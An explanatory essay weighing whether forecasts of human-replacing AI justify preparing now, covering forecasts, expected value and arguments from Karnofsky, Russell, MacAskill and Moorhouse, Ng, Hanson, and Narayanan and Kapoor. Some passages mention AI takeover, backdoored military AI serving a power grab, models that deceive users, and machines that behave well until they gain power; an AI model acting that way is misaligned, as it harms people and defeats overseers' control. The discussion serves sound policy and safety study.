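# Does the expected arrival of human-replacing AI justify preparing now?

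## What the question asks and what its terms mean

Artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the work people do does not yet exist. Many researchers expect it within a few decades, and some expect it within a year or two. The question is whether this expectation alone is a good enough reason for governments, companies and charities to start preparing now, before anyone knows quite what the technology will be like.

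Suppose a government learns that machines able to replace most of its country's workers will probably arrive within twenty years, and it must decide what to do this year. It could pay for research on keeping such machines under control, write new liability laws, or collect better figures on who is losing work to software. It could leave the matter alone for a decade, reasoning that the machines may look nothing like what officials now imagine. Or it could spend the money on vaccines and air defence, because a pandemic or a war could come much sooner. The forecast does not settle the choice, because "probably" leaves room for error and "within twenty years" could mean next year or two decades from now.

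### Human-replacing AI and its neighbours

Human-replacing AI is AI that can do most or all of the work people do, cheaply enough to make replacing them practical. The closest published definition is in Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which describes systems that could perform the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or behind more than half of its wages, "unaided" and for about what it costs to employ people. A program that lets one accountant do the work of three doesn't meet this definition because it still needs the accountant, and a system that does the whole job for fifty times the accountant's salary doesn't meet it because it is too expensive.

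The definition concerns what machines could do, and employers may not use them for all of it until much later. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gave the AI researchers they surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* the same instruction: "Think feasibility, not adoption." Any delay between feasibility and adoption gives the government in the example more time to adjust, so it needs to know which one a forecaster is predicting.

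Three other terms turn up in the same debates, often as if they were synonyms.

Karnofsky defined his term *transformative AI* by its consequences, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could do this by replacing most workers, but Karnofsky listed two other routes. AI might do all the work of human scientists in developing a new technology that then remakes the economy, or surveillance and autonomous weapons might become powerful enough to cause a change that large themselves. Either could happen while most people kept their jobs. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, but that figure covers all three routes together, so it is not an estimate of the chance of mass replacement. Some writers also use "transformative" for much smaller changes, which is why *The Transformative Potential of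 Artificial Intelligence* (2019) separates several levels of transformation.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled people across most mental work, though forecasters define the details differently. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gave its panel an unusually exact definition. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could meet this definition and still be unable to wire a house or lift a patient out of bed. If it cost five times the wage, few employers would have much reason to switch. AGI in this sense could therefore exist for years without human-replacing AI. The median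 expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, with a midpoint estimate of 2050 if they do. A footnote in the same publication sets a higher bar than the 90th percentile, requiring the AI to beat "the top human performance".

Other definitions of AGI don't use percentiles. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, described it as a single system with high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argued that this combination would allow digital systems to replace people wholesale. FutureSearch compared how the views of well-regarded forecasters had changed over time, and defined AGI as machines that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. Its analyst conceded that this shared definition was "a bit of a stretch" for some of those forecasters.

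The *superhuman AI researcher* is a much narrower milestone. It is one of a series of stages that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The first stage is an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. Next come the superhuman AI researcher, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and finally superintelligence, which is far better than the best humans at nearly all of them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) place the superhuman AI researcher at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. They expect it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

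That forecast concerns a single occupation, whose members work almost entirely on computers. It matters for other jobs because AI that does AI research could speed up the arrival of AI that does other things. The size of that speedup is uncertain. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, superintelligence sometimes follows within months, and sometimes the acceleration fades until developers obtain more computing power. Lifland and colleagues therefore make a separate forecast for AI that can automate all white-collar work, giving a 35–65% chance that it arrives before 2028. Neither forecast covers when AI could replace nurses in a hospital.

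The definition of human-replacing AI can change its forecast arrival by decades. The best evidence for this comes from Grace and colleagues, who surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. They asked 774 when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*, and the combined answers gave an even chance by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close together because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

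Grace and colleagues do not know why the two results differ. Before answering, the people asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, and picturing particular jobs may have made full automation look harder. Some may have been thinking of adoption despite the instruction. A minister who read only the first result would plan for people now in mid-career, but might reasonably leave the problem to the next century after reading only the second.

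### What counts as preparation

Preparation is work done before such AI arrives in order to improve the outcome. It covers very different activities, at very different prices.

Some preparation is technical research. Baum (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gave the example of harmful side effects. Designers of a military drone want it to attack terrorists without killing civilians, and designers of a future superintelligence that trades shares would want it to do so without attacking anyone. In both cases the problem is a machine that does damage while pursuing its goal, and researchers had no general method of preventing that. Baum argued that work on this problem is useful for present machines even if superintelligence is centuries away.

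Preparation can also include new laws. Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers whose systems combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which would make them answerable for harm without proof of negligence. Developers of more limited and controllable systems would get legal protection in return. Building institutions is another form of preparation, and it can be as simple as holding regular conferences. *Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early policy paper in Cambridge University's repository, recommends these so that policymakers, academics and companies can share what they know. Preparation also includes monitoring the effects of AI. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) links to dashboards on which the university's Digital Economy Lab tracks how AI use is changing employment and job growth. Planning for particular scenarios and training specialists are forms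 of preparation as well.

These measures differ in lead time, which is the time between starting a measure and having it ready for use. A team can build a dashboard in months. Training enough specialists to staff a regulator takes years, and an international agreement may take longer. A government with twenty years to prepare could postpone the dashboard at little risk, but postponing the agreement would be riskier.

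Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI to gain time. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or substantial pacing because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. Unlike the other measures, pacing would delay the AI's arrival and any benefits it would bring, so it needs a stronger justification than a conference or a set of statistics does. Someone can therefore favour most of the other measures and oppose pacing.

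### Three claims that are easy to run together

"We should prepare for AI" can mean any of three claims, and people often use evidence for one to support another.

The most modest claim is that some preparation is worth its cost. The usual test is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the chance that human-replacing AI arrives within the period is 10%, and a programme costs $10 million. If the programme is useless unless the AI arrives, it breaks even if it would save $100 million in that case. That is a small saving for a measure meant to protect a national workforce, and a programme like Baum's, which has benefits in the meantime, would need to save even less. Caps on computing power, which Aguirre also wants, would cost far more and would have to prevent far more harm. This calculation leaves out the option of waiting.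 To justify starting now, the programme should also do better than the same programme started five years later, when officials will know more.

A stronger claim is that preparation deserves more than it now gets. Showing that the first $10 million was well spent does not establish this, because the claim depends on how much governments and companies already spend and on what the *next* $10 million would buy. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the US National Science and Technology Council, accepts only the modest claim. It considered machines with broad, human-level intelligence "very unlikely" within twenty years, yet it advised the government to monitor AI worldwide for early warning of important changes. The council's technology committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy", in a passage reproduced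 in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. Grace and colleagues, however, found broad agreement among AI researchers that work on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority than it did. That supports the stronger claim for one kind of preparation, but it does not show how much more would be enough.

The most demanding claim is that preparation deserves priority over other urgent problems. To judge it, a government has to compare preparation with what the same money and able officials would achieve against pandemics or the risk of war. In 2016, Karnofsky was setting priorities for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that could choose among many causes. He wrote that the risks of advanced AI would probably still have been one of its focus areas if he had not believed in a real chance of transformative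 AI within twenty years. But he needed that belief to rank them as highly as he did. Refuting the forecast may therefore lower AI's priority without removing it from the list.

### From "premature" to a matter for governments

In the 2010s the common answer among AI researchers and officials was that preparation was premature. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared work on preventing evil AI to combating overpopulation on Mars, in a remark quoted by Karnofsky. Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Rachel Lomasky still thought it "far too soon to begin forming policy on AI" in *AI May Teach Us Many Lessons… When It Arrives* (2018), an essay for the online journal Cato Unbound. There were always dissenters, who Baum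 said wanted action at once because the possible catastrophe was so large, however distant. Around 2021 Karnofsky argued at length for taking such AI seriously in *The "most important century" blog post series*, on his blog Cold Takes. Officials later began to expect it sooner. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, recalled that when the European Union negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050"; by the time she made these remarks, quoted by the Centre for Future Generations, she expected it the following year. The 2026 edition of the Stanford study finds that risks once seen as pure science fiction are emerging and that governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security, according to the summary by Smith (2026), *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. The meaning of "short"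 and "long" timelines has changed too. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that ten to twenty years used to count as a *short* timeline, and a reason to start work, while many people who hold "long" timelines now expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years.

As of December 2026, no AI system can yet do most of the work people do, but AI systems write software and prove new mathematical theorems with little human help. Smith lists both fields among those that people had believed were beyond AI's reach. AI systems also help build their successors. According to Lifland and colleagues, the independent evaluator METR estimated in November that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

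### Three positions and where they part

The first position is that governments and others should prepare now, and on a larger scale than they do, because the stakes are very high and some measures take years to get ready. Some opponents would wait, or would rely on ordinary adaptation through existing regulators, courts, retraining and general resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb and recover from harms it did not foresee exactly. Many of them accept that some preparation is worthwhile but deny that it needs to grow much yet. Others would put war, pandemics and other known dangers first. They can agree that work on AI deserves more support than it gets and still hold that the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

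Four disagreements separate these positions. The first is how far to trust the forecasts, which differ by decades when the question is worded differently. The second is whether early work is worth more than later work, when the machines will be easier to study but less time will remain. The third is how AI compares with war and pandemics in its risks, current spending, and what more spending would achieve. The fourth is whether present AI systems are an early warning of human-replacing AI or impressive tools that provide little evidence of when, or whether, it will come.

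## The case for preparing now

The case for preparing now doesn't require anyone to know when human-replacing AI will arrive. It rests on five premises:

1. Human-replacing AI is likely enough within the next few decades to be worth planning for.
2. Its effects on society would be very large.
3. Some of the bad outcomes would be hard or impossible to reverse.
4. Work done before it arrives can make the outcome better.
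5. Governments, companies and charities are doing too little of this work.

Other versions divide the argument differently. In the forum post *SSC Discussion*, a reader summarised an earlier version by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander's version gives no date and starts from the claim that humanity will eventually build human-level AI unless it destroys itself first. Qureshi (2026) puts more weight on speed in *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. She thinks AI might transform society within decades or less, and that even a 10% chance of this would be enough reason to prepare.

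The expected-value test shows how the case for preparing depends on each premise. Suppose again that the AI has a 10% chance of arriving and that mishandling it would cost $10 trillion. Suppose also that a research programme would lower the chance of mishandling it, if it arrives, by one in ten thousand. Multiplying the three numbers makes the programme worth $100 million. Halving either the chance of arrival or the stakes reduces that to $50 million, which may still be more than the programme costs. If the research doesn't change the chance of mishandling, it is worth nothing, however large the other two numbers are. If it raises that chance by one in ten thousand, it does $100 million of expected damage.

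The conclusion therefore depends most on the premise that early work helps. The probability and the stakes only magnify the work's effect, whether good or bad. Irreversibility explains why the work has to be done in advance. A government can raise unemployment benefits after layoffs begin, but it may be unable to act after a permanent dictatorship takes hold.

The premise that too little is being done supports only the stronger claim that preparation deserves more effort than it gets. Qureshi cites a 2025 analysis that counted just over 1,000 people working on existential risks from AI, meaning risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. She thinks the true number is a few thousand, about as many as work for one conservation charity, The Nature Conservancy. The field is small, but a field can be small because nobody knows what to do in it, in which case more staff would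 not help much.

### Karnofsky's version

In *Call to Vigilance* (2021), the last piece in his "most important century" series, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He therefore thought it quite likely that no such AI would exist by 2036. His argument did not depend on transformative AI arriving within a few years, and proof that it was at least ten years away would barely have weakened his case.

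Karnofsky expected very large effects because of a feedback loop, which he illustrated in Cold Takes with a small farming society. Eight people grow eight units of food and have eight ideas, each of which raises the harvest by half. The harvest grows to 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205 units, which feeds 205 people, who then have 205 ideas. He thinks the economy worked roughly like this for most of history. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI that could automate science and technology would restore the loop, because a society could spend its extra resources on running more AI researchers.

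Karnofsky considered the assumption of full automation the weakest point of the series, and in *Weak point in “most important century”: full automation* he asked what would happen if AI could do only 99% of what scientific progress requires. The remaining 1% might hold everything up. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, including two years of clinical trials that nobody can speed up. An AI that did all the other work overnight would make drug development five times as fast, which would be wonderful for patients but far short of an explosion in scientific progress.

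He accepted most of this, but answered that AI might not have to automate the whole economy, only a few activities: making better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. He admitted he had not demonstrated this thoroughly. If he was wrong, AI might still matter as much as other major technologies, and governments would still have reason to retrain workers and update the law. But they would have more time to notice mistakes and correct them.

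The series also relied on *lock-in*, the possibility that the people in power or the dominant ideology could stay in place for billions of years. Past regimes have ended because rulers die, new generations want different things, and no government can watch everyone. Karnofsky thought advanced technology could remove all of these sources of change. He was less sure that it would end competition between societies, an objection that had been raised against him on the blog Overcoming Bias.

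In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Karnofsky then considered what would follow without lock-in. He concluded that this century could still be the last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to a world run by something very different. This claim is weaker, since later generations could undo some of the mistakes, but it is enough for the argument above, which requires only that *some* outcomes be hard to reverse. Human extinction would be hard to reverse even without lock-in.

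### Russell's message from the aliens

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the case for preparing now with a story in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As Henshall retold it in TIME in 2023, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30–50 years, and receives an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of office.

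The joke works because nobody would treat thirty years' notice as a reason to ignore the aliens' message. The aliens might be friendly, but people would want to find out, and to know which defences or treaties take decades to arrange. The comparison holds for AI to that extent, and it doesn't depend on a short timeline. In Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson quoted Russell's estimate of about eighty years, along with his warning that a single conceptual breakthrough might bring superintelligent AI quite suddenly. Hanson read him as asking only for a few people to look into the problem.

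The story makes the arrival of human-replacing AI seem much more certain than it is. Karnofsky's figures imply a one in three chance that it won't arrive this century, and if it does, it could come next year or in 2090. If the aliens' email were that uncertain, people would still answer it, but they would probably be less willing to reorganise the economy around planetary defence.

A bigger difference is that people are building the AI. Henshall pointed out that Russell himself spent the first half of his career helping to build it. Preparation is more promising than it would be against aliens, because developers can change what they build, delay it or decide not to build it. But preparation is also riskier, because it could make AI arrive sooner, which preparing for aliens could not do. For example, a government that funds a national AI project to prepare for advanced AI might speed up its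 arrival and leave less time to make it safe.

In March 2023 Russell and more than 30,000 other people signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. He said afterwards that "humanity returned to the office" that month. The story gives people a good reason to prepare now, but it doesn't show how to do it.

### Why Karnofsky called for vigilance

Karnofsky had the same difficulty at the end of his series. Writers who draw attention to a neglected problem usually finish with a call to action, but he issued a "call to vigilance". He asked readers to take the few steps that looked good on almost any view, and otherwise to prepare to act later by learning about AI and policy, moving their careers closer to the subject and getting to know others who cared about it.

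Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?* describes two ways of looking at AI development. In the "caution" frame, the worst dangers come from developing AI too fast, so countries should cooperate and take their time. In the "competition" frame, who develops it first matters most, so the better governments and companies should hurry.

People who agree that the stakes of AI are enormous can still disagree about whether a policy is valuable or dangerous. For example, a proposal to double public funding for AI development in a democratic country would appeal to those who focus on competition, because they expect it to make a democracy more likely to lead. Those who favor caution would object that it shortens the time available for safety research and pushes rival countries to speed up.

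Much depends on how hard the *alignment problem* is, meaning the problem of building powerful AI systems that do not pursue harmful goals of their own. If it is very hard, haste could be disastrous, but if it is easy, it matters more who leads AI development. Karnofsky cited an informal survey, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which estimates of the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future ranged from less than 5% to more than 95%. He took both caution and competition seriously, but he feared that people would focus on competition by default, because beating the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding an accident and often pays better.

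He still thought four kinds of work were clearly valuable: technical research on alignment, research on the open strategic questions, efforts to make governments more thoughtful and humane, and building a community of people who take the problem seriously. The research would be useful partly because it could show which larger measures help. He thought money alone would not achieve much, and that even $1 trillion sent to the right place would not let everyone relax.

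Karnofsky has since become more optimistic about finding useful work. He told Wiblin in an interview for 80,000 Hours that people with almost any skills could now find a way to help, though by then he worked at Anthropic, which builds the technology. Having more useful jobs available also does not show which large policies are wise. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has a similar worry about such policies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he believes that governments will have to act, but he warns that regulations commonly backfire or worsen the problem they target, and he wants them to be as simple as possible.

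### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that there is much more to prepare for than misaligned AI. Their central claim is that once AI can substitute for human researchers, the world will probably see a century's worth of technological progress in ten years or less.

They estimated that AI's total research capacity was growing at least 25-fold a year, because models were becoming about ten times as efficient and the computing power available to run them was growing about 2.5-fold. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. AI's rapid growth makes little difference to overall progress while AI contributes only a small part of the world's research. Once AI matches the human contribution, overall progress depends mainly on AI's growth rate.

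To work out how much extra research a century in a decade would take, they used a standard economic model:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

Here S is total research effort, A is the level of technology reached so far, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 means doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent −2.4 means ideas become harder to find as technology advances. To make progress ten times as fast, research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It must then grow by 40% a year to keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, which multiplies it by about 29 over a decade. In total, research effort must increase roughly 620-fold over the decade.

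In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, once AI research effort reaches the human level, it grows fivefold each year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. Because research also needs laboratories and slow experiments, they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which is still far below the projected growth.

The margin depends on the model, however. In a footnote they try a version in which each additional researcher helps less because many experiments have to run one after another, which is also Karnofsky's worry about the last 1%. The ten million-fold increase then only just produces the tenfold acceleration, and they concede that "the case no longer seems clear". They reply that AI could design much better experiments and often replace them with simulations, and that mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine did not. That makes a large acceleration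 plausible, but a full century of progress in a decade is less certain than the main calculation suggests.

A smaller acceleration could still cause trouble, because human institutions would not speed up with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In their scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They also point out that in 2020 the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The delay may have been partly due to a law requiring 15 days' public notice, which faster research would not have shortened.

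They call the resulting problems *grand challenges*, meaning developments that could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand, depending on how they are handled. Eight are below, with reasons each might need attention before superintelligent AI is available to help.

| Grand challenge | Example | Why it may not wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems with their own goals disempower people | It could happen before people have AI they can trust |
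| Destructive technologies | Engineered pathogens or swarms of insect-sized drones | Weapons could come before defences |
| Concentration of power | A small group seizes a country with automated forces | The group would control any later AI |
| Damage to public reasoning | AI that argues persuasively for any falsehood | It could mislead voters before it can help them |
| Value lock-in | A regime staffs itself with copies of perfectly loyal AI | Once it is in place, nobody may be able to remove it |
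| Digital minds | Companies create AI systems that may be able to suffer | Early laws and habits could last |
| Space | One country takes most of the solar system's resources | Treaties made soon could set precedents |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that neglect safety overtake careful ones | Rivals may agree to restraint only before one is ahead |

They add the challenge of sharing enormous new wealth, and allow for problems nobody has thought of. The list is long and partly speculative, but the items are largely separate, so a reader who finds the fight over asteroids far-fetched can still worry about pathogens.

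### Concentration of power, step by step

A dictator today depends on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can leak or stall, and a ruler who loses the support of enough of them falls. A leader whose army, police and civil service ran on obedient, human-replacing AI would need far less consent, and could put down an uprising with machines that would not change sides. People outside office could also pose this danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a company that builds its own automated force, and insiders who plant secret instructions in a military's AI.

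None of this requires superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the danger would probably come earlier than an AI takeover, because AI could seize power more easily with the help of people who are already powerful. Better AI might arrive a year later and be able to design a fairer constitution, but it would belong to the people who had taken over.

Governments could prepare by spreading data centres and chip production across several democratic countries and keeping the most capable models available to many different parties. Developers could decide in advance when an AI should refuse an order. Suppose a military AI has instructions to obey both the constitution and the president, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. Someone has to decide how confident the AI must be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses, and it would be better to decide this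 before a president has a stake in the answer.

Rival countries could also agree to share the gains from superintelligence. Suppose a country thinks it has a 20% chance of winning the race and controlling all the world's resources, and will otherwise end up with nothing. A treaty that guarantees it 20% of the resources gives it the same share on average with none of the risk. Most governments should prefer the treaty, because the first fifth of such vast wealth is worth far more to them than the last fifth. Such a deal is possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner has no reason to sign once the race is over.

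One gap in this argument is that the winner would have as little reason to keep the treaty as to sign it, and might be too strong for anyone to punish for breaking it. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such commitments credible is very challenging, and hope that AI itself could help. Spreading AI development widely also has a drawback, because competing developers have more reason to cut corners on safety. Some people therefore want to merge development into a single project, but that would put more power in fewer hands. MacAskill and Moorhouse establish that some of the options have a deadline, but Karnofsky's question about which actions help and which harm is still open.

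### Could advanced AI solve these problems itself?

On one view, alignment is the only thing worth working on before superintelligent AI arrives. If the AI has dangerous goals, it will take over and the other challenges will no longer matter, and if it is safe, people can ask it to solve them.

The objection is right about some kinds of work. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of searching for new drugs. If AI will soon do this far faster than people can, extra searching by people today helps patients only until the AI arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also postpone most work on advanced nanotechnology and on technology for reshaping people's preferences. But the objection never defeats the whole case for preparing, because the case for alignment research still stands.

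MacAskill and Moorhouse's main reply is that superintelligence may arrive too late to help. An attempt to seize power could succeed before superintelligence exists to prevent it. Some decisions will also be hard to reopen. They expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. A superintelligent adviser that arrived in the 2030s could be too late to help write those rules. It also takes time to replace and train people. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, so many of those in charge when the technology arrives will have taken their posts beforehand.

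Preparation can also determine whether governments use AI's help. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that American and British civil servants on sensitive work could not easily use the best publicly available AI models. If officials revised the security rules and trained staff now, governments would be able to use that help months earlier, at a time when months might matter a great deal.

The reply is convincing for power grabs and treaties. It is weaker for problems that develop slowly, because people could use each generation of AI to deal with the difficulties caused by the previous one. How much preparation can wait therefore depends on how sharply progress accelerates, which remains uncertain in the economic model. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond partly by favouring measures that require little sacrifice if the explosion never comes. One is the *if-then commitment*, a promise to adopt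 particular safeguards if tests reveal a dangerous capability. Apart from the cost of designing and running the tests, a company that makes such a promise gives up little until the danger appears.

Karnofsky applied a similar test in Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*. He rejected the view that AI needs no special preparation because it will merely bring the same future sooner, but he did not think every foreseeable problem called for action today. For example, he doubted that a universal basic income would be any easier to pass now than after AI had put large numbers of voters out of work.

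## The case for waiting or for ordinary adaptation

People who oppose a large new effort to prepare for human-replacing AI hold two different views. Some think the technology is too distant for anyone to know what work would be useful now. Others expect very capable AI, possibly soon, but think it will change society slowly enough for firms, courts and regulators to adapt, as they did to electricity. A government that held the second view would have much more to do this year than one that held the first.

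### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng made his comparison with Mars in Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots* in early 2015, when he worked on AI at the Chinese search company Baidu. He guessed that AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, which was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

People can sometimes start early on a distant problem, but Ng's stronger claim was that nobody had anything to start with. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms from the ones he was using, and he cited machine translation as evidence. The best systems had been trained on almost all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, yet they translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it.

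Few people would now rely on Ng's dates, since even the later of the two dates from Grace and colleagues' survey falls only about a century after he spoke. His evidence is also weaker now, because large language models have made translation programs fairly easy to build, although they still learn from far more text than any person reads. Researchers also have actual behavior to study now, since leading AI models sometimes deceive their users and developers routinely test for it.

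Ng thought unemployment caused by AI was a more urgent problem than rogue AI. He expected machines to displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers, and he told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was hiding this problem. His comparison was an argument against working on rogue AI, and it gave governments no reason to ignore mass unemployment.

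### Hanson and the sudden leap

In the 2017 Overcoming Bias post *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Robin Hanson pointed out that most organisations, such as companies, cities and nations, are more powerful than any individual, and in his view smarter, but none has destroyed the world. Outsiders restrain them without knowing much about their inner workings. Victims can sue a company, customers can leave it and voters can change the law. Its owners also have good reason to keep it under control, since they lose their investment if they fail. Hanson expected these checks to keep working on organisations that used advanced AI, so he saw little reason for the rest of society to worry "many decades or centuries" ahead.

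His main exception was a scenario called *foom*, in which a small team discovers a much better design for its AI, and the improved AI helps the team find more improvements while everyone else advances slowly. Within hours or months, the system becomes better than the rest of the world combined at stealing resources or inventing things. Law and competition can no longer restrain it, so safety depends on how the team designed it at the start.

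Hanson stressed that foom requires a single team to outrun all the others. AI could become far smarter than people, arrive soon and make the whole economy grow much faster without that happening. He thought foom unlikely, and concluded that early work on AI risk was worth much less than its supporters believed. The only other motive he could see for such work was a wish for the present generation to control all future ones, which he considered very hard and perhaps not worth doing.

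Robin Hanson still thought it was the wrong time for a large effort when he spoke to AI Impacts, a research group, in 2019. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he expected people to understand the problem better later. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to him, quotes his comparison with people in 1500, who could have done little to control the weapons and organisations of the twentieth century. The reply grants that the comparison has some force but denies that it fits AI today, because people in 1500 had no aircraft to examine, whereas today's researchers can experiment on AI systems that already do some of the work in question.

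Hanson's doubts about a sudden leap have held up better than his dates. As of May 2026, competitors could match the best AI models within months, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, so no team had left the others far behind. But the checks that Hanson relied on could fail without such a leap. A ruler with an obedient AI army could ignore them even if rival countries had AI that was just as good.

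### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest version of the case for ordinary adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they expect its largest effects to take decades, because a laboratory advance has to pass through four stages before it changes the economy, and each stage limits how fast that can happen.

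The process starts with *invention*, when researchers develop a new method such as the large language model. This can happen quickly, although researchers sometimes focus on popular ideas and overlook better ones, as when they neglected neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's effects would be slow even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

A company then has to turn the method into a product that works outside the laboratory. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect more useful data, but this took over two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Tests can also mislead developers. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the company Epic, looked accurate until hospitals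 used it and it missed two thirds of cases. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which did not help it find patients whose doctors had not yet noticed the condition.

*Adoption* comes next, as people learn when the product is useful and change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

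The last stage is *reorganisation*. Factory owners who installed electric motors gained little at first, because they kept factories laid out for the old machinery. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Electricity had no clear effect on productivity figures until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station.

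Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason to doubt that most work will be automated at any particular moment. When machines take over a task, that task becomes cheap, and people move to tasks machines cannot yet do. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems exactly what to do and supervising them, much as factory workers came to supervise machines.

They describe all this as the median outcome, without giving probabilities. A government could agree with them about the median and still want to prepare for a much faster change, just as homeowners insure against fires they don't expect.

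### Why they distrust probabilities of catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of many similar drivers, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards in the deck, but estimates of AI catastrophe have neither kind of support. Multiplying such an estimate by the stakes, as in the expected-value test, gives a result no more reliable than the original guess. The effects of policies to reduce the risk are also uncertain, and some may increase it.

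"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. A 10% estimate of the chance of nuclear war over the next decade is different, because more observations are unlikely to settle it.

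Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary testing to catch dangerous machines. If a company told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and the robot stole them, the company would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. Such testing would catch a machine that misbehaves in minor jobs, but it might miss one that behaves well until it has more power. They reply that deception is an engineering problem, and that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect it. Much of the dispute about risk depends on whether developers could still detect deception this way in systems more capable than today's.

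The asteroid comparison doesn't show that preparation can wait. If astronomers needed ten years to build a spacecraft that could deflect YR4, and five to find out whether it would hit, a 2% chance of impact might justify starting to build it at once. If a risk is speculative, that is a good reason to do more research, but how much else to do depends on lead times and costs.

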